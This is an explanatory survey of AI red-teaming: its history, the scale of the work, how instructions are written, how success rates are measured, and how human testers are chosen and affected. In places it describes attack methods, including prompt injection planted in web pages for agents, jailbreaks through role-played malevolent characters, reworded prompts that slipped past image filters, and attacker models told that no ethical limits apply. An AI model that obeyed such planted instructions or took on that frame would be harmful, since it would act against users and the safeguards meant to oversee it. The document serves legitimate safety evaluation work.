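# Scaling AI red-teaming: human expertise, test quality and the well-being of evaluators

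## What red-teaming is and why its growth is a problem

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or produce harm, so that its developer can fix the fault. A red-teamer might try to talk a chatbot into writing hate speech, steer an image generator past its filters, or hide instructions on a web page for an AI agent to read. Red-teamers may be employees of the company that built the system, contractors, outside experts, volunteers, or crowdworkers who take small paid tasks online. They work in campaigns, which are rounds of testing with a set target, scope, team and period. The system they attack is called the target model. Demand for this work has outgrown the number of people who can do it well, and the work often means writing and reading disturbing material.

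### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming probably comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a board game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The term itself is American. During the Cold War the US military assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in exercises and probe for weak points, and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) trace the colour to the Soviets instead. They also mention a much older relative of the idea, the Devil's Advocate, a role the Catholic Church established in the thirteenth century to question the case for new saints.

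Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, began using red teams to assess classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the attacker in Eligible Receiver, a five-day Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks. Companies later adopted red-teaming too. In computer security, a red team does more than a penetration test, in which the defenders know that someone is looking for weaknesses. It may arrive unannounced, trick staff into giving up passwords, or enter the building in person.

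When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. By the following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers were attacking large language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Their job was rather different from testing a computer network, where an intruder either reaches the payroll database or does not. A language model's failure is often a piece of text, and people may disagree about whether it is a failure at all. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sorted 104 research papers by whether the risks they covered were open to this kind of disagreement. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, so most of the field depends on somebody's judgement. Nineteen dealt only with things that no one wants in any context,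 such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither.

Some researchers think AI red-teamers have moved too far from the practices of their predecessors in security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teamers should also attack the ordinary software around the model. Security teams, in turn, neglect AI components. None of the papers in the 2025 paper's review described a cyber red team exploiting one.

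### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a bakery chain puts a chatbot on its website, tells it never to reveal the staff discount code, and runs a small red-teaming campaign to test whether the chatbot obeys. The table lists the campaign's steps in order, and the last column shows what people would write or read at each step if the subject were violent extremism.

| Step | At the bakery | Harmful material a person writes or reads |
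|---|---|---|
| Scope | The team fixes the chatbot version, the rule under test and what counts as breaking it | Writes definitions and sample attacks; reads past incidents |
| Recruitment | The chain picks two security staff and ten shop assistants who know how customers talk | Usually none, unless applicants do a trial task |
| Attack | Testers send 200 messages across five scenarios, such as a customer who claims to have lost a staff card | Writes the attack and reads the reply, often over many turns |
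| Grading | A grader marks each reply | Reads attacks and replies in bulk |
| Triage | An engineer sorts the suspected failures and looks at the worst first | Reads the most serious and the most doubtful cases |
| Report | The team documents each confirmed failure and how to reproduce it | Writes it up, with quotations; those who must fix it read them |
| Retest | After the fix, testers repeat the attacks that worked and add new variants | Writes and reads again |

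The grader is the person or model that decides whether a reply is a violation and how serious it is. A reply that contains the whole code is easy to grade, but one that gives only the first three characters, or a code the chatbot made up, is harder. Triage is the step of deciding which replies a person should examine. A suspected failure becomes a finding only once someone has confirmed and documented it. The made-up code may well not qualify, because it doesn't unlock a discount.

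The usual headline number is the attack success rate. If ten of the 200 messages draw out the real code, across four of the five scenarios, the team can correctly report a rate of 5 per cent by counting attempts or 80 per cent by counting scenarios. Chouldechova et al. (2024), in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argue that such rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

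People encounter harmful material at six of the seven steps. Automated red-teaming, in which an AI model such as GPT-Red writes and refines the attacks, takes over much of the writing but does less to reduce the reading. If a model sends 200,000 messages where the bakery's staff sent 200, there are a thousand times as many replies to grade. Even if a second model grades them, someone still has to check the grades.

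### Why there is more to test

New models arrive constantly. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for their developers and runs public red-teaming contests, publishes its results model by model. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 reports, five of them dated between 10 and 18 November. Its contest from 16 to 27 November drew 4,508 red-teamers, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through 157,308 times. Spending one minute on each break would take one person about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Skill was scarcer than participation, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 entrants, about a quarter, managed any break.

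Each test has also become harder to set up. When Gray Swan opened its contest platform in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones, getting them to break their own rules, within about a day. Companies now deploy agents, which browse the web and act on a user's behalf. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new problem called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or forum post and waits for an agent to read them. To test for this, someone must build a realistic environment that the agent cannot escape, and then build the attack inside it. A contest on this technique alone in autumn 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes.

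Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team the leading models. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at it. The contest community still has about 15,000 members, which Fredrikson credits to the company's efforts to keep people engaged. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells testing and recruits testers. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice, so the shortage may be partly due to a lack of training.

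Languages and media also multiply the cases to test. Researchers have got past safeguards by writing in languages that a model handles poorly, yet most testing still takes place in English, as Majumdar and colleagues note. Google DeepMind's *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) covers harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe or biased pictures, a problem that disproportionately affects users from underrepresented communities. According to the paper, automated methods lack the cultural knowledge to catch these failures, and people who have it are expensive. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes a similar gap for language models. Research concentrates on technical exploits and malicious attacks, so replies that are wrong for the user's age or culture can go unnoticed.

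Then there is the law. Since 2 August 2025 the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has obliged providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code is quite specific:

- Providers run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, and a full risk assessment before it goes on the market.
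- They check that their safeguards hold under adversarial pressure, jailbreaking included.
- Evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would be typical evidence.
- Teams get enough time, and 20 business days is the minimum that the code suggests for most evaluations.
- Independent outsiders test the model as well, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified.

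Three of the five November reports in Gray Swan's tracker concerned Google DeepMind models and were dated no more than eight days apart. A team that gave each of those models twenty business days, or four working weeks, would have had to run the campaigns at the same time. The code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would carry these duties, but they also warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might soon cover hundreds of models. The pressure has eased in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times, but the next administration rescinded it.

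### Volume, judgement and well-being

The HEARTS workshop met in Barcelona on 14 April 2026 at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers. Its organisers came from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Edinburgh, Google, Microsoft and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. They described the core tension as "scaling AI red teaming while centering human expertise and well-being".

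The three conflict with one another. If a programme runs more tests with the same few experts, those experts spend longer reading harmful material. If it passes the work to models or a large crowd, it spares the experts but loses some of their judgement. If it keeps the experts and shortens their hours, it runs fewer tests. The workshop's paper, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* by Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), proposes looking for ways to ease these trade-offs through libraries of ready-made scenarios, role prompts for red-teamers, and methods of calibrating automated testing against expert judgement. The paper sets these out as a research agenda and does not measure how well any of them works.

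Researchers have known about the problem for a while. An earlier workshop paper, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), asked how companies select red-teamers, what blind spots the tests have, and how harmful content affects the people who handle it. It found that few researchers, if any, had studied red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice. Gillespie and colleagues see red-teaming repeating the history of content moderation on social media. Platforms realized late that they needed people to review posts, hired many of them on insecure terms, and largely ignored the psychological harm until outsiders forced them to address it.

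### Is it security theatre?

These problems would matter less if red-teaming found nothing. The best-known doubts about its value come from a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues. Besides the 104 papers, they examined six public exercises: five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and one at DEF CON. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what a team should report afterwards. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Only half of the exercises led to any published examples of harmful output, and none came with a full account of its costs. Every exercise exposed problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater".

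Their own evidence also holds the main argument for doing it anyway. In all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and developers had already put each of these models through other evaluations, commonly toxicity scores and question-answering benchmarks. The point about releases is weaker than it sounds, because a developer that repairs a fault may have no reason to hold the model back. What outsiders could not tell, in most cases, was whether the repair had worked. (The authors had only public reports to go on, and say so.)

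Developers concede much of this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own operations, calls scepticism about current efforts healthy, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) acknowledges that methods, goals and outputs vary between sectors. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers replaced the previous year's mass prompt-hacking with a more procedural exercise that imitated a realistic evaluation, according to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. But *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, still found that two tests of the same system for the same harm could have instructions with almost nothing in common.

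Majumdar and colleagues distinguish a useful exercise from a performance by whether anyone then tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not broken something else. More testing does not ensure that any of this happens, and it can repeat the same tests. In one of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teamers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce and left others unexplored. A larger group with the same time limit would probably do the same.

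## Setting the scope and writing the instructions

Testers who keep returning to the easy kinds of harm may only be doing what their instructions allow. Before a campaign starts, its organiser has to choose which harms and which version of the model to test, define what counts as a failure, limit what testers may do, and decide how they record their attempts. Testers receive these decisions as instructions, sometimes only a few lines long.

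### Choosing the harms and the model

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* gives four aims: to discover new risks, look for ways around existing safeguards, draw on specialist knowledge, and get an assessment from people with less of a stake in the result. Different aims call for different instructions. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature noticed that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, a fault that an organiser could easily have left off a list of things to test. Checking a filter is a narrower job. Testers of DALL-E found substitute descriptions that got sexual images past its filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

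The procedure has four steps, which OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also summarises:

1. Decide what to test, and recruit people to suit.
2. Choose which version of the model they get.
3. Give them an interface, instructions and a format for their findings.
4. Sort the results, and turn some of them into automated tests for later models.

Deciding what to test starts with threat modelling, or working out who could cause what harm to whom. OpenAI's own staff set the first priorities, because they have seen early test results and know what the model is likely to be good at. Outside testers then extend the list or make it more specific. For the o1 family of models, testing covered jailbreaks, prompts about planning real-world attacks, safe use in the natural sciences, and broader topics such as the models' ability to do AI research. The white paper pairs each area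 with questions, some much harder to answer than others. A tester can see from the replies whether a model refuses to support violence, but to judge whether it makes a cyberattack meaningfully faster or cheaper, the tester also has to know how long the attack would take without it.

Testing an early version of a model gives developers more time to respond, but a later version is closer to what the public will use. A model without safeguards shows the underlying risk, but it can be awkward to use, and the results may be out of date by release. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the planned safeguards, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that surround a live product. Only the released product has all of these protections in place, but the public is already using it. The type of access also affects what testers can do. Those with a programming interface can send attacks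 by script, while those with the ordinary consumer app see what customers see.

### Defining a failure

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers who measure jailbreaks rarely specify what counts as success. It recommends setting in advance the criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals that the test should represent, and the conditions under which attackers work.

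Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote for an earlier study, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. One prompt in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any reasonable reading of those policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category for two OpenAI models, and had taken them as evidence that the models were breaking an explicit ban.

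People read the same conversation differently, even with a written rule. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 8,360 conversations in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break a safety policy. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. Some also blamed the tester rather than the chatbot when the chatbot behaved well at first but gave way under pressure. The raters' agreement score was 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was about values, but some came from different readings of the instructions, which the organisers could have prevented by adding a sentence on fiction and another on pressure.

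An exploratory campaign can't define every failure beforehand, so OpenAI partly decides what counts as one afterwards. Staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, consider whether to write one. This leaves room for unexpected discoveries, but a success rate from such a campaign would be hard to interpret because the company sets some of the criteria after seeing the results.

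### Rules of engagement and records

Security testers call the limits on what they may do "rules of engagement". The instructions for one study, in which cybersecurity professionals attacked real computer systems, are a good model. Testers could do nearly anything except destructive actions such as deleting data. If they found that such an action was possible, they were to document it without carrying it out. They could restart a machine if an attack required it, but had to tell a named contact if it did not come back. If an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to be useful, they had to stop and ask permission.

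Feffer and colleagues, who reproduce these rules in their 2026 work on framing, found that instructions for automated attackers tend to do the opposite. Developers often tell the attacking model that no legal or ethical limits apply, because its safety training might otherwise make it refuse. An organiser who replaces people with models therefore loses a restraint and has to make up for it by restricting what the attacker can access.

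Some rules also affect what a campaign can find. In Meta's chatbot exercise, testers had to keep each message to 30 words and avoid openly offensive language. This probably encouraged subtler attacks, but it ruled out any that depend on a long, elaborate story. Campaigns also need a confidentiality rule, because criminals can use a jailbreak that works. OpenAI recommends strict access controls and responsible disclosure, and notes that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

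For each finding, OpenAI usually wants either the prompt and reply or the whole conversation, along with the category of harm, a risk level, and the reasoning behind that level. Findings alone are not enough to calculate a success rate because they leave out failed attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt therefore has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

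Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a published comparison that credited one jailbreak method with an 89 per cent success rate and a rival with 31 per cent. The first method had 392 replies to choose from for each harmful request, while the rival had only one. Researchers often can't correct such a comparison afterwards unless somebody logged the individual attempts.

### How much the wording matters

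Feffer and colleagues compared the instructions that organisers gave testers in the 228 cases, 38 of them run by people, and sorted the differences into thirteen dimensions. They then varied some of these dimensions in a simulation, as the last column of the table shows.

| Dimension | Range across the 228 cases | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of subject | Any harmful behaviour, or a single field such as medicine | Varied deliberately |
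| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured afterwards |
| Examples | None, or complete worked attacks | Measured afterwards |
| Definition of harm | None, or many categories with criteria for each | Measured afterwards |
| Expertise | Anyone, or only licensed professionals | Fixed |
| Target and access | Chat window on a text model, or programmatic access to a working agent | Five targets, one form of access |
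| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethics | Came with the source text |
| Role | One attacking role, or separate attackers, judges and reporters | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score fed back during the attack | Fixed |
| Reporting format | Free text, or a compulsory template | Fixed |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks; sometimes a cap on queries | Fixed |
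| Timing | Everyone together, or each at a time of their choosing | Fixed |
| Incentives | Flat pay, prizes, or an appeal to help AI safety | Not applicable |

The simulation began with five real sets of instructions for human testers, ranging from 73 to 373 words. They were written for exercises by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of precision, producing 45 sets in total. For bodily harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

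The same model wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with an existing automated method. Feffer and colleagues tried all 4,500 on each of five models with publicly available weights, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | Largest gap |
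|---|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | 2.2 points |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 4.3 points |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | 7.3 points |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | 3.6 points |

All four effects were statistically significant, although the one for definitions only narrowly so (p = 0.042). They were modest, and the four properties together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the statistical model. The choice of harm made a larger difference than the choice of source text. Moving from one kind of harm to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for moving from one target model to another. A developer that reports few failures may therefore have a safer model, or may have told its testers to look for different harms. Feffer and colleagues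 want organisers to publish their instructions or, where that would be dangerous, to describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

The average for precision combines opposite patterns. Narrower instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent and for physical harm from 14.6 to 12.5. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 and then rose to 22.7. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time under the broad instructions on physical harm but only about 5 per cent once the instructions named loss of life, probably because its developers had guarded that subject heavily. The instructions also differed in more than precision. For autonomy, the middle level covered copyright loss and the narrowest covered reproducing a long passage from a particular novel, which are quite different subjects from a chatbot taking over somebody's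 decisions.

The findings on examples and definitions need more caution, because the simulation did not assign these features at random. Only the texts from Anthropic and the UK institute contained examples, so the 7.3-point gap compares two documents with three others. One of those three, the rules for security professionals, was rewritten for physical harm and led the attacking model to ask a chatbot to check whether a roof hatch would open without a key. An attack like that may fail for reasons unrelated to examples. Only the texts from Meta and the UK institute contained definitions, and Meta's also had the 30-word limit.

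Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed commercial model and found effects in the same directions. When that model wrote the attacks, though, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant unless the researchers dropped the adjustment for source text. One would expect this if five documents are too few to separate the effects of these features from those of everything else in the documents.

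### Success rates and coverage

None of the attackers in this simulation was a person, and Feffer and colleagues say that it cannot replace a study with human participants. A person may get bored, ask the organiser what a sentence means, or ignore it. Some evidence suggests that examples influence people too. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions given to crowdworkers for writing 14 language datasets, and found that on average 72.7 per cent of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern. Workers can end up copying such a pattern.

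Copying examples could raise the success rate while reducing the variety of harms found. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples work by giving the attacker something to imitate, but they did not measure how many kinds of harm each set of instructions uncovered. Their count also ignored severity above the threshold, so a form for an imaginary energy drink that copied Red Bull's name and logo counted the same as a scene from a novel that explained how to extract a poison.

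Weidinger and colleagues provide better evidence on coverage, and theirs comes from human testers. In their STAR exercise, software assembled each tester's instructions from randomly chosen parts: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Testers chose their own topic. The researchers then grouped these conversations by theme, together with conversations from exercises at Anthropic and DEF CON that had looser instructions. The looser instructions did not produce a wider spread of themes, but the conversations clustered around different ones. DEF CON had clusters on passwords and personal data, for example, while about 42 per cent of the sampled STAR conversations fell into two groups on race and gender bias, as the organisers had intended.

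The researchers also included conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. About 44 per cent of these were in two groups, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis. In each of the three red-teaming exercises, those two groups accounted for at most slightly more than 1 per cent of conversations. STAR's testers could not upload documents, which explains part of the gap, and the comparison used existing datasets from different systems. Still, the gap suggests that structured instructions direct testers to the harms an organiser has thought of, and that telling people to explore freely does not reliably find the rest. An organiser could narrow the gap by basing part of the scope on users' complaints.

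Structure also has drawbacks for testers. Weidinger and colleagues used only five parameters because people can keep only so much in mind, and they warn that tight instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. For specialists, they suggest treating the parameters as starting points.

### Redrafting an instruction

Suppose the bakery chain now wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous answers about allergies. A manager writes a first draft:

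> Try to make the chatbot say something dangerous about allergies. Be creative!

Twelve testers could work on this for a day and leave the bakery unsure what they had tested. A testable version might read:

> Test version 2.3 of the chatbot, with its filters on, in the website's chat window. Play a customer who is allergic to nuts, milk, eggs, sesame or wheat. Hold two conversations of up to eight messages about each allergen. The chatbot fails if it says or implies that a product is safe for you when our allergen sheet lists the ingredient as present or possible. Referring you to staff is not a failure. Do not place orders or contact shops. Save every conversation, including those where nothing went wrong. Use the last box for anything else that worries you.

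| Change | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Names the version, filters and interface | Engineers can reproduce a failure and retest after the fix | No information about the phone app, or about the model without its filters |
| Lists five allergens | Sesame gets as much attention as nuts | Nobody tests mustard, or a customer with two allergies |
| Defines a failure by the allergen sheet | Graders should usually agree | Errors in the sheet itself go unnoticed |
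| Gives no sample attack | Testers use their own phrasing | Beginners may struggle to start |
| Fixes the number and length of conversations | The bakery can compare this round with the next | A chatbot that gives way at the ninth message passes |
| Forbids orders and calls to shops | Staff don't bake for imaginary customers | Nobody learns whether an allergy warning reaches the kitchen |
| Keeps every conversation and adds an open box | The bakery can calculate a rate, and may hear about a surprise | Somebody has to read much more |

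The redraft also leaves fewer conversations for each allergen. Twelve testers will hold 120 conversations, or 24 for each of the five allergens. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one sesame conversation out of twenty, the chance that all 24 miss it is 0.95^24, or about 29 per cent. Under the first draft, all 120 conversations might have been about nuts, which would almost certainly have revealed a fault of the same frequency there but taught the bakery nothing about sesame. With the redraft, the bakery learns something about all five allergens, but a clean result for any one of them is weak evidence. It would need about 60 conversations per allergen to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5 per cent.

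## Choosing, training and organising human testers

The bakery could give its redrafted instructions to twelve shop assistants and still miss a serious fault. Suppose the chatbot recommends a lactose-free cheesecake to a customer with a milk allergy. Lactose-free products still contain milk protein, so the answer is dangerous, but a tester who doesn't know this may approve it without opening the allergen sheet. A dietitian would notice the error, and so would most people with the allergy.

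### What expertise consists of

The dietitian has professional knowledge, which matters most where a layperson can't tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* gave the example of a model that explains how to make poison gas. Only a specialist can judge whether the instructions are accurate.

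Testers may also need to know a language and the culture around it. Another interviewee described how a model answered a user who asked whether long phone use would affect their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester who knew only one of these languages would find only one of these faults. Fluency alone may not be enough. A third interviewee noted that opening a reply with "that's a good question" is ordinary in English but sounds strange in Korean.

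Some people know the harm from experience. For example, the parent of a child with a nut allergy knows that customers ask whether they can scrape the nuts off. Weidinger and colleagues count such lived experience as expertise, alongside professional and academic knowledge. Probing a model is a separate skill, which includes knowing when to rephrase a request, when to keep a conversation going and when to give up.

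Another ability is noticing failures that nobody listed. If the chatbot adds, unasked, that a mild reaction to walnuts will pass by itself, it hasn't broken the bakery's rule about unsafe products. A tester who is checking only that rule will move on. Few people have all of these abilities, so a programme has to decide which people it needs for which tasks.

### Crowdworkers and contests

Anthropic's early red-teaming relied on crowdworkers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe how 324 workers in the United States, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, attacked an AI assistant 38,961 times. The instructions asked them to make it "behave badly" and left them to decide what was harmful. The researchers randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes with four kinds of safety treatment. After each message, a worker saw two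 replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a failure and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

By these ratings, about 35 per cent of attempts succeeded, but the ratings were not very reliable. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. An automatic harm score showed more clearly that models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they got larger, while the other three kinds showed no such trend.

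About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was at drawing out harmful replies, and found that some were particularly good at it. Controlling for these differences left the comparison between models largely unchanged. But a campaign that hires 300 people may get most of its attacks from about 50 of them, who may not be the most effective.

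Payment probably made this worse. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or under $2 each, so a worker who hurried earned more. Some wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and submitted it repeatedly with different words. No worker asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs, and Anthropic did not know whether workers who asked about explosives or drugs could judge the answers. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white and one was Hispanic. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff successfully attacked the models by having them play a malevolent character, a method that did not appear in the workers' data.

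An open competition lets anyone enter and pays for results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces and services. Only about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per success, excluding the cost of building the simulations, running the models and judging the results.

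What the entrants produced was a stock of attacks that worked well beyond their original targets. The organisers selected 4,700 of them and tried these on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With ten tries per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, so a success against a strong model told the organisers more than one against a weak model. (Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rates shouldn't be read as current.)

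However, entrants could only attack the scenarios the organisers had set up. Each of the 44 scenarios had its own goal and success criteria, and the prizes rewarded the number of breaks, speed and being first, but not pointing out harms the organisers had overlooked. Some groups of nearly identical attacks worked on five or more behaviours, so there were fewer separate faults than the 62,000 breaks. An AI system gave the first verdict on each attempt, and experts from the institute heard appeals. This process suits questions such as whether an agent opened another patient's medical records, but is less suited to judging whether a response contains an insulting stereotype.

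### People the harm is aimed at

Lived experience should help testers most when they are looking for stereotypes. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom other Koreans often regard as less able. The researchers selected people who had felt the effects of this prejudice and asked them to spend 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express it. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

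Participants based attacks on their own experiences. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in the area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he had the chatbot act out such a parent's conversation after an interview. Participants also noticed things that an outsider might overlook. They most often flagged replies that assumed regional universities were inferior (35 times), for instance by treating graduates of Seoul's top universities as the successful ones. In 27 cases the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it.

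Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, and each participant judged their own attacks. The study therefore shows that people can turn experience into attacks, but not whether outsiders would have done worse. Participants' distress also rose during the session, which is a reason to check that their involvement is necessary.

In their STAR exercise, Weidinger and colleagues compared insiders, who belonged to the demographic group targeted by an attack, with outsiders, who did not. Insiders carried out about half of the attacks on each group. They got the model to break the targeted rule in 26 per cent of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29 per cent. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the figures were 41 per cent for insiders and 35 per cent for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

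Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, against 39 per cent for outsiders. (The paper's running text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, which does not match its tables.) Nearly all of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50 and 41 per cent. For stereotypes they were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more inclined to excuse a reply because it included a disclaimer, but they also judged a chatbot more harshly when it failed to contradict a user's offensive remark. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so most of the comparison is between people who read different conversations.

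Whether outsiders see more or less harm than members of the targeted group can depend on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content aimed at Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A programme that relied on outsiders could therefore miss some failures and report others that members of the targeted groups would not consider failures.

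Background also affects judgements when the content isn't about the rater's own group. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. The researchers repeated part of the analysis without the sexual and gender-related images, and concluded that pictures of women did not explain the difference. The question raters are asked also matters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), ratings of generated images differed between ethnic groups, but demographic gaps were narrower when raters judged how harmful others would find an image than when they gave their own view.

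Matching raters on a single trait is therefore rather crude. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that traits affect judgements of harm in combination, and that political differences, for example, become more pronounced when combined with people's experience of toxic behaviour online. A campaign also needs several raters from each group to tell the group's view from an individual's. These raters can be hard to find. Weidinger and colleagues fell short of their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, even though they needed only residents of the United States who could work in English.

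These studies support asking affected people to judge replies and suggest realistic situations more strongly than they support asking them to carry out large numbers of attacks. However, the evidence on attacking is limited to one Korean stereotype and one set of American groups.

### Staff, outside experts and their organisations

Employees know how the system works and can test it before anyone else sees it. According to Gillespie and colleagues, employees also tend to have secure jobs, but may not be free to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public. They may have no training in languages, history or law. Outside experts can fill some of these gaps if a company recruits from a wide enough range of fields. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on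 online platforms.

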